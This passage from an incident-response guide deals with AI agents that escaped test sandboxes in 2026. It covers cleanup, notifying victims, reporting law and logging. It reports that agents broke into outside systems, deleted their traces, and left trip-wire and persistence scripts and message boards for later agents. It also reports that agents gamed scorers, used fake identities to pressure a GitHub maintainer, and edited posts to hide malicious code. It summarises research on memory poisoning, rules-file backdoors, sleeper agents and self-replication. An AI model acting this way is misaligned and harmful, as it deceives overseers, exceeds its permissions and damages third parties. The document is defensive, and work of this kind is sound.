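The counts of accounts and pods cover what responders removed, which may be less than what agents created. OpenAI's timeline records that agent-created pods and disks disappeared at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. It does not identify who deleted them, but the timing suggests the agents did. Swarm traces also found that agents had tried to remove traces of their work. Responders should therefore use the control-plane log to count what agents created. If the log shows nine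 new pods and only six remain, they still have to investigate the other three.

Speed matters here too. An agent created one of the administrator accounts at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the shutdown began. Until then, anyone with the password could have used the account.

Disabling the 311 repositories was better than deleting them at once because it stopped the messages but could leave the contents for investigators. OpenAI does not say whether outsiders connected through the load balancers, and this may be hard to find out because cloud load balancers often record individual requests only if the customer has turned on request logging. Without those records, responders can use flow logs to see whether unfamiliar addresses exchanged data with the exposed machines.

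The image is the clearest case of a foothold that apparently went unused. It had the same name as a trusted image for CyberGym, a security test similar to ExploitGym, and could have run automatically if OpenAI had created or restarted a target container for that test. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to get Artifactory to serve modified test targets but never saw them succeed, which supports OpenAI's finding up to 13 July.

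Two agents agreed to run scripts that checked whether each other's modified images were still in place and restored any that had disappeared or changed, so that the images would survive if either agent crashed. Deleting an altered image might therefore not have been enough. Responders should stop such scripts before deleting the images, then check again later.

### Code that acts after the run has ended

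Some agents left scripts to run after they had shut down. They were trying to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. One agent proposed what Wijk and colleagues call trip-wires, which are scripts that send information to the message board when another program opens a certain file. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried them.

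The investigators counted 351 trip-wire messages up to 13 July. Some were false alarms caused by agents opening the file themselves while testing, but a few clearly came from the real scorer. The agents that left the scripts gained nothing from them. One agent removed its trip-wire minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its own score was too high.

If responders open files on a live system that still has network access, they could set off one of these trip-wire scripts and alert other agents, so it is safer to work on an offline copy. They can find scripts that have already acted by looking for messages, requests or file changes dated after a run ended. A late message could also have come from another agent using the same name, so responders need to trace it to the machine that sent it.

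### Notes and instructions for later agents

Unlike an ordinary foothold, which gives an intruder access, a note can help an agent that already has access but does not know what to do with it. The July message board kept working this way after its main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues report that a later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and began signing messages as the earlier group had.

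OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July had erased an earlier board, but agents can leave notes in several places. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents exchanged messages on a second Artifactory server on 17 June. The timeline does not show whether responders rebuilt that server too. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise several kinds of board since at least May. Other companies' agents have reportedly done the same.

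Searching file contents is not enough to find such notes. On the main July board, agents wrote messages in directory names and also used descriptive fields attached to stored files. Responders should check names and descriptions everywhere that several runs can write to, including caches, package servers and outside repositories.

To show that a note had an effect, responders need the transcript of an agent that read it. The July transcripts suggest that the effect can be large. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The board was probably not the only reason, since most of its agents wanted to fool the scorer anyway, but they learned how from the board and found work to do there.

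An agent can also leave instructions in files that other agents normally trust, such as the file of standing instructions that many coding assistants read whenever they open a project. *Rules File Backdoor* (2025), by the AI security company Pillar Security, showed that hidden text in such files could lead the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot to add harmful code. The instructions spread when somebody copies the project.

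After an agent has had write access to a repository, responders should review its instruction files and documentation as carefully as its code. An ordinary scanner for malicious code may miss a malicious instruction written in plain English. Responders' AI analysts are also at risk because they read everything the agent left. These analysts should treat that material as evidence and never follow instructions in it, and they should not have the credentials or network access to act on them.

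### Poisoned memory

Some agents keep a memory between sessions, usually as notes or summaries. When an entry seems relevant, the harness adds it to the model's prompt, so one false entry can affect many later runs. Deleting the document that the false entry came from does not remove the entry from memory.

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An agent on Amazon's Bedrock platform read a malicious web page, and instructions from the page ended up in the agent's stored summary of the session. In later sessions, the agent followed them and sent the user's conversation history to an outside address.

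An attacker may be able to plant entries in an agent's memory without a web page, just by sending the agent queries. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong and colleagues did this to agents whose memory several users shared. More than 95% of their attempts to plant an entry succeeded, and about 70% of the attacks then produced the harmful result.

These rates may be too high for agents that people have used for a long time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil et al., 2026) tested such attacks on agents for medical records and found them far less effective when the memory already contained legitimate entries, presumably because the false entries had to compete with them. Automatic filtering was difficult because a strict filter could reject every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

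Attempts to poison memories also happen outside laboratories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember those companies as trusted sources. The companies had hidden many of the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page. Their aim was marketing, but an attacker could use the same method to plant more harmful memories.

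The July agents may have had access to another agent's memory. On 12 July, they used a stolen token to open an internal Hugging Face storage bucket called moon-bot-memory. The name suggests that it held a bot's memory, but OpenAI's report does not explain what was in it. The report describes access to the bucket but no changes. If the bucket kept old versions of its files, responders could check for changes directly. Otherwise, the safest option would be to restore the memory from a copy made before the intrusion or clear it.

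To find out whether a planted entry affected a run, responders need a record of the entries that the harness put in the prompt. Many transcripts provide this because they contain the whole prompt. Without that record, responders can repeat the task in a sandbox, with and without the entry, and compare the results. They need many runs of each kind because models often behave differently when they repeat a task.

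### Behaviour learned in training

Searching files will not reveal what a model has learned. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the July prototype found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some cheating. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead obtained the program, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

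The agents that regained control of Artifactory on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI says the agents' model was distinct from Astra and had different later-stage training, where much of a model's behaviour takes shape. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not show that Astra lacked the behaviour. Responders would need to test each related model separately.

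One test compares saved versions of the model from before and after the period of misuse. Investigators give each version the same blocked task and a shared folder, then count how often it uses the folder to contact other agents. The test needs many runs, because if a model does this once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of missing it.

Data generated by the model may also have to be removed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. If the July prototype had produced training data for models with the same base model, removing the transcripts that mention hacking might not be enough.

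It is unclear whether the prototype left anything behind. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether it would have contributed to commercial models by generating training data, and OpenAI removed from their report some details of how it trained and used the prototype.

Further training may not reliably remove a learned behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. The July behaviour arose by accident and had no secret trigger, so it may be easier to correct. Going back to a checkpoint from before the period of misuse is more reliable, if the developer can accept losing the later training.

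### Self-replication and copied weights

A copy of the model would be the most serious thing an agent could leave behind, because it could keep working after the developer had shut down every known run. The UK AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* to test the skills this would take, which it divided into obtaining resources, copying model weights out, installing the copy on other computers and keeping it running (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025).

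The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of them. On only the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

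"At least once in ten attempts" is a lenient standard for one agent but a strict one for thousands. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

**1 − (1 − q)¹⁰**

This passes 50% when *q* is only about 7%. But an agent has to complete every step to replicate. If it had a 50% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

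Success rates were higher in later tests. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though it thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had reported in 2024 that two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Those models' weights were already on the machine, so the trials didn't test whether a model could get access to its weights, which is the hardest step for most commercial models.

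All these results predate the July agents, which obtained outside computing power, storage and credentials on real systems. None of the accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face or the outside investigators reports that agents copied model weights. The best-known leaks of weights involved people. Somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, and Mistral, a French AI company, blamed a customer's employee for a leak in 2024.

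Responders can check for copied weights partly by looking for transfers large enough to contain them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it at one gigabit per second would take more than two hours, and the transfer should appear in flow logs. An agent that copied only five gigabytes a day to avoid attention would need 200 days. If responders have complete flow logs for the storage that held the weights and find no transfers that could add up to a terabyte, they can be fairly confident that no full copy left by that route.

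An agent could also continue without copying its weights. It would need only its notes, a stolen key to a commercial model and a program that runs an agent. Swarm traces found that the July agents had interacted with other language models on Hugging Face, although this does not mean that they tried to continue their work that way. Responders should look for unexplained use of stolen AI service keys as well as copies of the original model.

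### Cleaning or rebuilding

Responders can clean a system by removing each foothold, or rebuild it by installing a new copy from sources they trust and discarding the old one. Cleaning usually causes less disruption, but it works only if they find every foothold. If a system has 30 footholds and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they will find all 30 only about 21% of the time.

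Artifactory's cache would have been almost impossible to clean by hand. Wijk and colleagues estimated from a random sample that more than 90% of the 18.8 million entries outside the message board also came from agents cheating on security tasks, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS article, argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that the agents may partly have invented. Lee also co-wrote *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The paper takes a similar view and lists "immutable infrastructure", the practice of replacing machines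 instead of repairing them, among the measures that worked.

This is good advice for machines, but it does not replace the investigation. Hugging Face had to decide which third to rebuild, and a wrong decision would have left an infected machine in the other two thirds. Rebuilding also cannot show what data the agents copied. Responders should save an image of each machine before rebuilding it, so they can keep investigating after it is back in service.

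What a rebuild removes depends mainly on where the foothold is:

| What remains | Does rebuilding the server remove it? |
|---|---|
| Local accounts, plugins and scheduled jobs | Yes, unless responders restore them with the old settings |
| An altered image or package | Only if the new server gets a clean copy from elsewhere |
| The flaw that let the agent in | Only if the new version or its settings fix it |
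| Cloud roles, load balancers and VPN devices | No |
| Stolen credentials and copies of data elsewhere | No |
| Notes and agent memory | Only what was on that server |
| Behaviour learned in training | No |

When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it removed the known footholds and fixed the flaw behind them, but agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet about 47 hours after the new server came online. The earliest run in the outside investigators' transcripts had started only about three hours before that.

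OpenAI had also removed the shared credential from new workloads, but according to its online timeline, agents could create the new message board's directories without logging in. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anything left over from the old server helped them, so more thorough cleaning would probably not have kept them out.

After 19 July, OpenAI did a second rebuild that included the database and storage as well as the cluster. It also removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes, so agents there could no longer look for another flaw in it. Removing a service that agents do not need is more reliable than rebuilding it.

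If responders do need it, they should restart in stages. They could begin with a few dozen closely monitored runs on a network with no route to the internet. Some of these runs should include the impossible tasks that led agents to look for a way out in July. Agents got out within hours last time, so even a day of such tests could have given OpenAI a useful warning before it launched tens of thousands of runs.

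## Tracing harm to outside organisations and telling them

An agent that has been on the internet may have affected organisations whose systems its operator cannot search. For example, the operator has no logs from a company the agent broke into or a website where the agent filled in a form. Responders therefore have to use their own records to work out who may have been harmed, then ask those organisations to check theirs.

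### Following the trail without the logs

Responders start by listing every outside destination that appears in the transcripts, harness logs and network records. They can usually set aside ordinary downloads from approved sites, but not uploads, logins or form submissions to those sites.

Next they identify who owns each destination. The public registration of a network address often lists only a hosting company. The site name in the DNS log is more specific, and if the owner is still unclear, the hosting company may agree to pass on a message to its customer.

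Some services hide where traffic went. In July, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing sent data through Tor, a network that relays traffic to disguise its origin. AISI's monitoring showed data leaving through Tor, but a network log doesn't normally show the final destination of such traffic. Link shorteners cause a similar problem, because a log of site names shows only the shortening service. In both cases, the agent's own requests are the best evidence, since a tool call often contains the full address.

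Staging accounts can lead responders to victims that the agent never contacted from the operator's network, as the storage account with Hugging Face's credentials did for OpenAI. Responders should ask the service hosting the account who else downloaded the files. If the files were public, strangers may have copies, and the files' owners need to know that too.

As OpenAI and Hugging Face found, an enquiry works best when it is specific, such as "Did anyone connect from these two addresses between 14:00 and 16:30 UTC on 3 May?" The same message should ask the organisation to preserve its logs. Replies often contain new addresses or accounts, so responders repeat the search until no new ones appear. Replies may also correct the operator's records, for example by showing that a deletion the agent reported had failed.

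### The effects of Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, so neither company could rely on its own records alone. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July, it told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. By 9 September, Anthropic had notified everyone it knew was affected, including in the fourth incident.

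| Model | Effects disclosed on 30 July | Added on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, then used one security company's credentials | Reached that company's live database |
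| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not found this incident | Broke into third parties' systems in January |

The deleted records are an important addition. A company that knows only that someone accessed its database will look for copied data and stolen passwords. If it knows about deletions, it will also compare the database with a backup, preferably before overwriting its oldest backup. Anthropic's private notice may have mentioned the deletions before its public account did.

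Contacting the owners of all 9,000 scanned targets would take 1,500 hours at ten minutes each, and most internet-facing systems receive scans all the time. It makes more sense to contact only the owners of systems where the agent went further than scanning, and to publish the source addresses and times so that the other owners can check for themselves.

Mythos 5 also left traces at companies it never broke into. To get a phone number for an email account, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors. Responders would have to find out whose credentials they were and whether any payment went through, even though the attempt was unrelated to the test's target.

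### How one package reached parties the agent never chose

PyPI is the public registry from which most Python software is installed. An agent that publishes a package there cannot know who will install it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did not know the security company existed when it uploaded the package. The company's scanner automatically installed the package to check it for malware, exposing credentials that the model then used.

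Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments. Such vendors are about as well prepared as recipients can be, yet one of them still lost control of a live database. The scope of the incident therefore includes anyone whose data was in that database, and they may be customers of the vendor with no connection to Python or AI testing.

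A malicious package that is harmless to nearly everyone can still lead to another break-in if enough systems run it. If each system has a 5% chance of exposing a usable credential, the chance that at least one does is 54% for 15 systems and more than 99% for 100. These numbers are only illustrative because they assume that systems fail independently, and systems that share the same settings may fail together.

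Responders can trace a package mainly through the registry's download records and, if the package sent data to a collection point, the files stored there. The download records show how often the package was downloaded, but PyPI's public statistics are anonymised and a download does not prove that the code ran. The files at the collection point show which systems ran the code, but omit any that ran it and could not connect. Responders should use both sources and ask the registry whether it can contact the people who downloaded the package.

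PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Removal stops new downloads from the registry but does not delete copies on computers or in companies' package caches, which may keep supplying the package. A notice to the registry should therefore list every version and its fingerprint. Mythos 5 published three versions, and a search for only one could miss the others.

### Unintended actions on real websites

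On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a wider group of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

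Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) lists a university server and a state agency's database among the affected systems. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the behaviour was rare. The review was still under way, so the list could grow.

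The clearest case involved a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

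Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Going by the dates, the delay was 81 days. The spam filter prevented any known harm, but a convincing tip could have taken detectives' time or reached a victim's family in that time.

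The order of Anthropic's search helps explain the delay. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests, where its worst incidents had occurred, then for equally severe incidents elsewhere, and then for less severe cases. That order is reasonable for finding break-ins, but submitting a false murder tip through a form requires no hacking, so a search that ranks cases by technical severity will put it near the bottom.

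Listing every form an agent submitted would have been a useful early check. Searching only for government web addresses could have missed the police site, because its address ends in .com. Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody could have guessed from the task which organisations to contact.

Affected organisations may notice the problem before the developer does. Rijo reports that the operator of da.gd, a link shortener Claude had used, contacted Anthropic. Developers therefore need a public contact address for such reports, and staff who can match an outsider's log entry to a specific agent run.

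### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI detected its own incident much faster. On 28 July, its security team noticed the Tor traffic coming from a system used for cybersecurity tests. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models in which the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

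| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share of affected runs is 8% overall but 21% for Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the 21% figure. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because UK AISI had turned off safeguards and mistakes in some prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

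In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment.

An incident can affect people without affecting any system. Someone who argued with a false identity needs to know it was an AI agent, so they can distrust its other messages and check any files it sent. AISI and GitHub notified the users the model had interacted with and removed what it had left on the site. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

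When somebody publicly challenged the proposed code on GitHub, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which could have misled a later investigator. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Responders should ask the site to save the edit history before removing anything, and to disable the accounts as well as delete the posts.

### What a useful notice contains

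The owner of an affected system must be able to act on a notice without reading the operator's transcripts. The example below is a notice to a fictional company whose database an agent entered.

| What to include | Example | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Times | 3 May, 14:02 to 16:30 UTC, accurate to within a minute | Save and search the right logs |
| Addresses | Two source addresses, and each page the agent requested | Separate the agent's requests from normal traffic |
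| Accounts | The agent used one existing account and created another | Disable the new account and review both |
| Data touched | It read 312 customer rows and tried to delete four | Compare the table with a backup and identify the customers |
| Credentials to replace | A database key ending in 7Q4M | Revoke the key and look for later use |
| What is uncertain | No record of the agent's actions from 15:10 to 15:25 | Search its own logs for those 15 minutes |

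The last row may be the most useful part of the notice, but it is easy to leave out because it makes the investigation look incomplete. Without it, the owner in the example might assume that 312 rows is the total and stop looking, when the agent could have read another table during the missing 15 minutes.

The notice should also tell the owner privately which weakness the agent used, since the owner has to fix it. Operators should not put working keys in an email. A few characters or a fingerprint are usually enough to identify a key, and operators can send more through a secure channel if the owner needs it.

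An operator often still has a victim's data after the agent stops, because the transcript recorded what the agent read. The notice should state where those copies are, who can open them and when the operator will delete them. Deleting them immediately might destroy evidence the victim needs, so it is better to restrict access and agree on a deletion date with the victim.

A message from a stranger about a break-in can also look like a scam. The operator can make the message easier to verify by including a case number and asking the owner to call the phone number on the operator's public website. If nobody replies, as may have happened with the third organisation in July, the operator can contact the hosting company or the national computer emergency team.

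### Early notice or fuller notice

Operators have a good reason to wait before warning other organisations, because early findings are often wrong. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw its first explanation of its models' motives. An unnecessary warning takes up the recipient's staff time and may lead it to alert its own customers for nothing. But an affected company can replace a stolen password without knowing why the agent took it, so the operator doesn't need to establish the motive before telling the company about the theft.

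Waiting is riskier, because the password may still work and someone else may have found it. Logs also expire. AWS, for example, keeps its standard searchable history of administrative requests for 90 days, so a customer that learned in September about a January break-in would have lost that history unless it had saved the log elsewhere.

An operator should usually send the outside organisation a short first notice within a day of finding credible evidence of access. The notice should separate confirmed facts from suspicions and give a date for the next update. Police and companies sometimes keep a break-in secret to avoid alerting a human intruder, but this reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the operator has stopped all its agents.

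In the incidents above, however, the operators lost much more time before they knew what had happened than they did in preparing a notice:

| Incident | When the agent acted | When the operator found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | By 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |
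| UK institute | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before it published on 4 August, in GitHub's case |

For Anthropic's first three incidents, sending notices on the day of discovery would have cut only three days from a delay of up to nearly four months. Finding the incidents sooner would have shortened the delay far more. The UK institute found its incident within about three days because the agent's unusual traffic triggered an alert, whereas Anthropic had to search old transcripts. An agent with less unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed at the institute too, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

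Public disclosure can wait longer than private notice. Anthropic has withheld most organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Customers of those organisations then depend on them to pass on the warning.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The main AI laws put duties on the developer, while the main data protection and cybersecurity laws mostly put them on the organisation whose data or services the incident affected.

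| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Does it cover internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Doubtful if the model has never been on the market |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to its data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Yes |
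| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Yes, if the incident is significant |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, but only for very serious events |
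| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, so a break-in by an unreleased prototype probably falls outside its reporting duty. The case for reporting is stronger when the developer is testing a model it already sells, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, the duty covers only a "serious incident", which means one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying a few hundred database rows might not qualify, although it could if the rows contained sensitive personal data.

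Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to send a first report within two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU AI Act's separate rules on incidents with high-risk systems apply mainly to systems already on the EU market.

GDPR has no exception for a breach caused by someone else's AI test. If the database that Opus 4.7 entered contained personal data covered by the law, the company that owned it would have had to assess the breach and report it, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. The company would have had 72 hours to report, starting when it became reasonably certain that the incident had compromised personal data, which might have been soon after a clear notice from Anthropic. It could have sent the details in stages. If the risk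 to people was high, it would also have had to tell those affected without undue delay.

NIS2 covers cloud providers, data centres and many other businesses through national laws. It does not list AI development as a sector, but it may cover a developer that also provides cloud services. An incident counts as significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Theft of a cloud provider's signing keys might meet that test, but a refused login would not.

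California's law can cover internal testing because it does not require a model to have been released, but its reporting threshold is high. Reportable events include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of Anthropic's four incidents is known to have caused harm close to these levels.

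The AI laws apply to developers, so they would not have required the UK institute to report its own tests. More importantly, none of the five laws clearly requires a developer to warn an unrelated company that its agent has broken into the company's systems. GDPR requires a developer that already handles data for the company to tell it about a breach, and contracts may require more. But Anthropic had no such relationship with the security vendor whose scanner installed a package. A duty for developers to notify affected companies would close this gap. It should start when developers find credible evidence of unauthorised access, whether or not the model was in testing.

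## What to log before an agent is deployed

Some of the worst gaps in the 2026 investigations arose before the agents started work. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential, and the transcripts it supplied to outside investigators lacked timestamps for individual actions. Responders can partly work around such gaps, but an operator can prevent them before deployment with little effort.

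Responders to an incident nearly always need to know which run acted, what it reached, which credentials it held and whom to warn, so developers can plan logs for these needs before deployment. Other logging needs are harder to predict. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logs for AI systems, developers cannot fully know what is important until a system is running. This is a fair warning about faults and gradual changes in performance.

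### The minimum record

An operator should record ten things about every action an agent takes. The example is a fictional run that queries a company's customer database.

| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent run | Which run acted, and which run started it? | Run 8841, started by run 8830 |
| Model version | Which other runs used the same model? | Checkpoint name and a fingerprint of its weights |
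| Person or job responsible | Who can explain the task and stop it? | A nightly test job and the engineer who owns it |
| Credential used | Whose permissions did the agent have? | The ID of the reporting team's database key |
| Exact time | What happened first? | 14:02:10.482 UTC, entry 413 of this run |
| Full tool call and result | What did the agent ask for and receive? | The query and the 40 rows that came back |
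| Destination | Who else may have records of this? | The database's name and network address |
| Data read or changed | What do the data's owners need to check or restore? | Read 40 customer rows, changed none |
| Approvals | Who or what allowed the action? | None requested |
| Network activity, recorded independently | Did anything happen that the transcript does not show? | Firewall log: one connection, 12 KB received |

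No single system can record all ten reliably. The harness can record the run, the task and the tool call, but the database can better record which credential it accepted and which rows it returned. A firewall can record the traffic between them. If all three logs contain the run's ID, responders can join them without relying on timestamps and network addresses.

The harness should write one entry before it passes on a tool call and another when the result arrives. If the container crashes in between, responders can still see what the agent attempted and that the outcome is unknown. The harness should also save both entries before it shortens or summarises a long conversation. Numbering each run's entries helps responders spot deletions, such as a missing entry 413 between 412 and 414.

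The log needs a separate field for the data an agent read, because a tool call may not show it. If an agent runs a script and the result is just "done", the transcript doesn't show that the script opened 10,000 files. Only the storage service or a sensor on the machine can record those reads, so the operator should check before launch that read logging is on.

Several checkpoints can share a name, so a model's name may not be enough to identify it. If the service that runs the models logs a fingerprint of the weights with each request, responders can search for every copy of a checkpoint. Such a search could have found OpenAI's last running checkpoint sooner in July.

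Software increasingly approves agents' actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode where a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run tested. The log should name the reviewing model and any human reviewer, and keep what the reviewer saw.

The log should also include the limits the operator set for the task, so that responders can quickly see which actions broke them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to give the same limits to an automated monitor.

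The model's reasoning is worth storing too, since it was the best evidence of what the July agents were looking for. It isn't in the minimum record because companies that use a commercial model often get only a summary of its reasoning, and a model's stated reasons can be misleading. Developers who store the reasoning should keep it separate from training data. Anthropic tries not to train on reasoning because doing so may teach a model to hide its thinking, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

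### A separate identity for each run

Each run needs its own identity so that responders can tell its actions apart from those of other runs. OpenAI says it had designed its research environment before the incident partly to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". The shared Artifactory credential worked against that aim.

Giving each run its own identity takes a few steps:

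1. The platform creates an ID and a short-lived credential when it starts the run.
2. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to the agent's permitted requests, so the agent never holds it.
3. Every service that accepts the credential writes the run's ID in its log.
4. If the run starts a subagent, the platform gives the subagent a new ID and records the parent's ID beside it.
5. The credential expires when the run ends.

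The second step also protects the credential, because an agent can't post a key on a message board if the key never enters its sandbox. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox, and the same practice would work for package servers and databases.

Parent IDs let responders find every process that came from one task. If a run starts four subagents and each of those starts four more, responders have 21 runs to stop and examine, and without parent IDs they might find only the first run.

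The operator can give each run a separate identity without creating a full account for it, by attaching a permanent label, such as AWS's source identity, to each session of a shared role. This addresses the main objection to separate identities, which is that tens of thousands of short-lived accounts would be hard to manage.

The network log should record which container sent each request, so that responders can find the run even when an agent uses a stolen credential and separate identities do not help. The operator should also set an alert for requests that use one run's credential but come from another run's container, since the two runs may be sharing it.

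### Keeping the log outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can hide its other actions, so the log should be stored outside both the sandbox and the cluster that runs it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters and could probably have changed any log stored only there.

OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is good evidence for keeping records outside the container, although OpenAI would have been least likely to notice an attempt that succeeded.

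In a safer arrangement, the harness sends its entries to a log service in a separate cloud account with different administrators. The harness can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The operator can also turn on write-once storage, which prevents anyone, including an administrator, from deleting entries until a set date.

Agents shouldn't be able to read the log either. It may contain credentials that other runs found, and it could show an agent what the monitors look for. Agents could also use a shared log to leave each other messages, as they did with Artifactory in July.

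The operator needs to decide in advance what happens if logging fails. ISO/IEC's draft requires technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. For an agent with powerful credentials or internet access, the safest response is to pause the run. But if every run pauses immediately, a short outage will stop a lot of work, so the harness could store entries elsewhere for a few minutes and pause the runs only if the log service has not recovered by then. The harness should also limit how much each run can write, and pause any run that reaches the limit, so that one very active agent can't fill the log for all of them.

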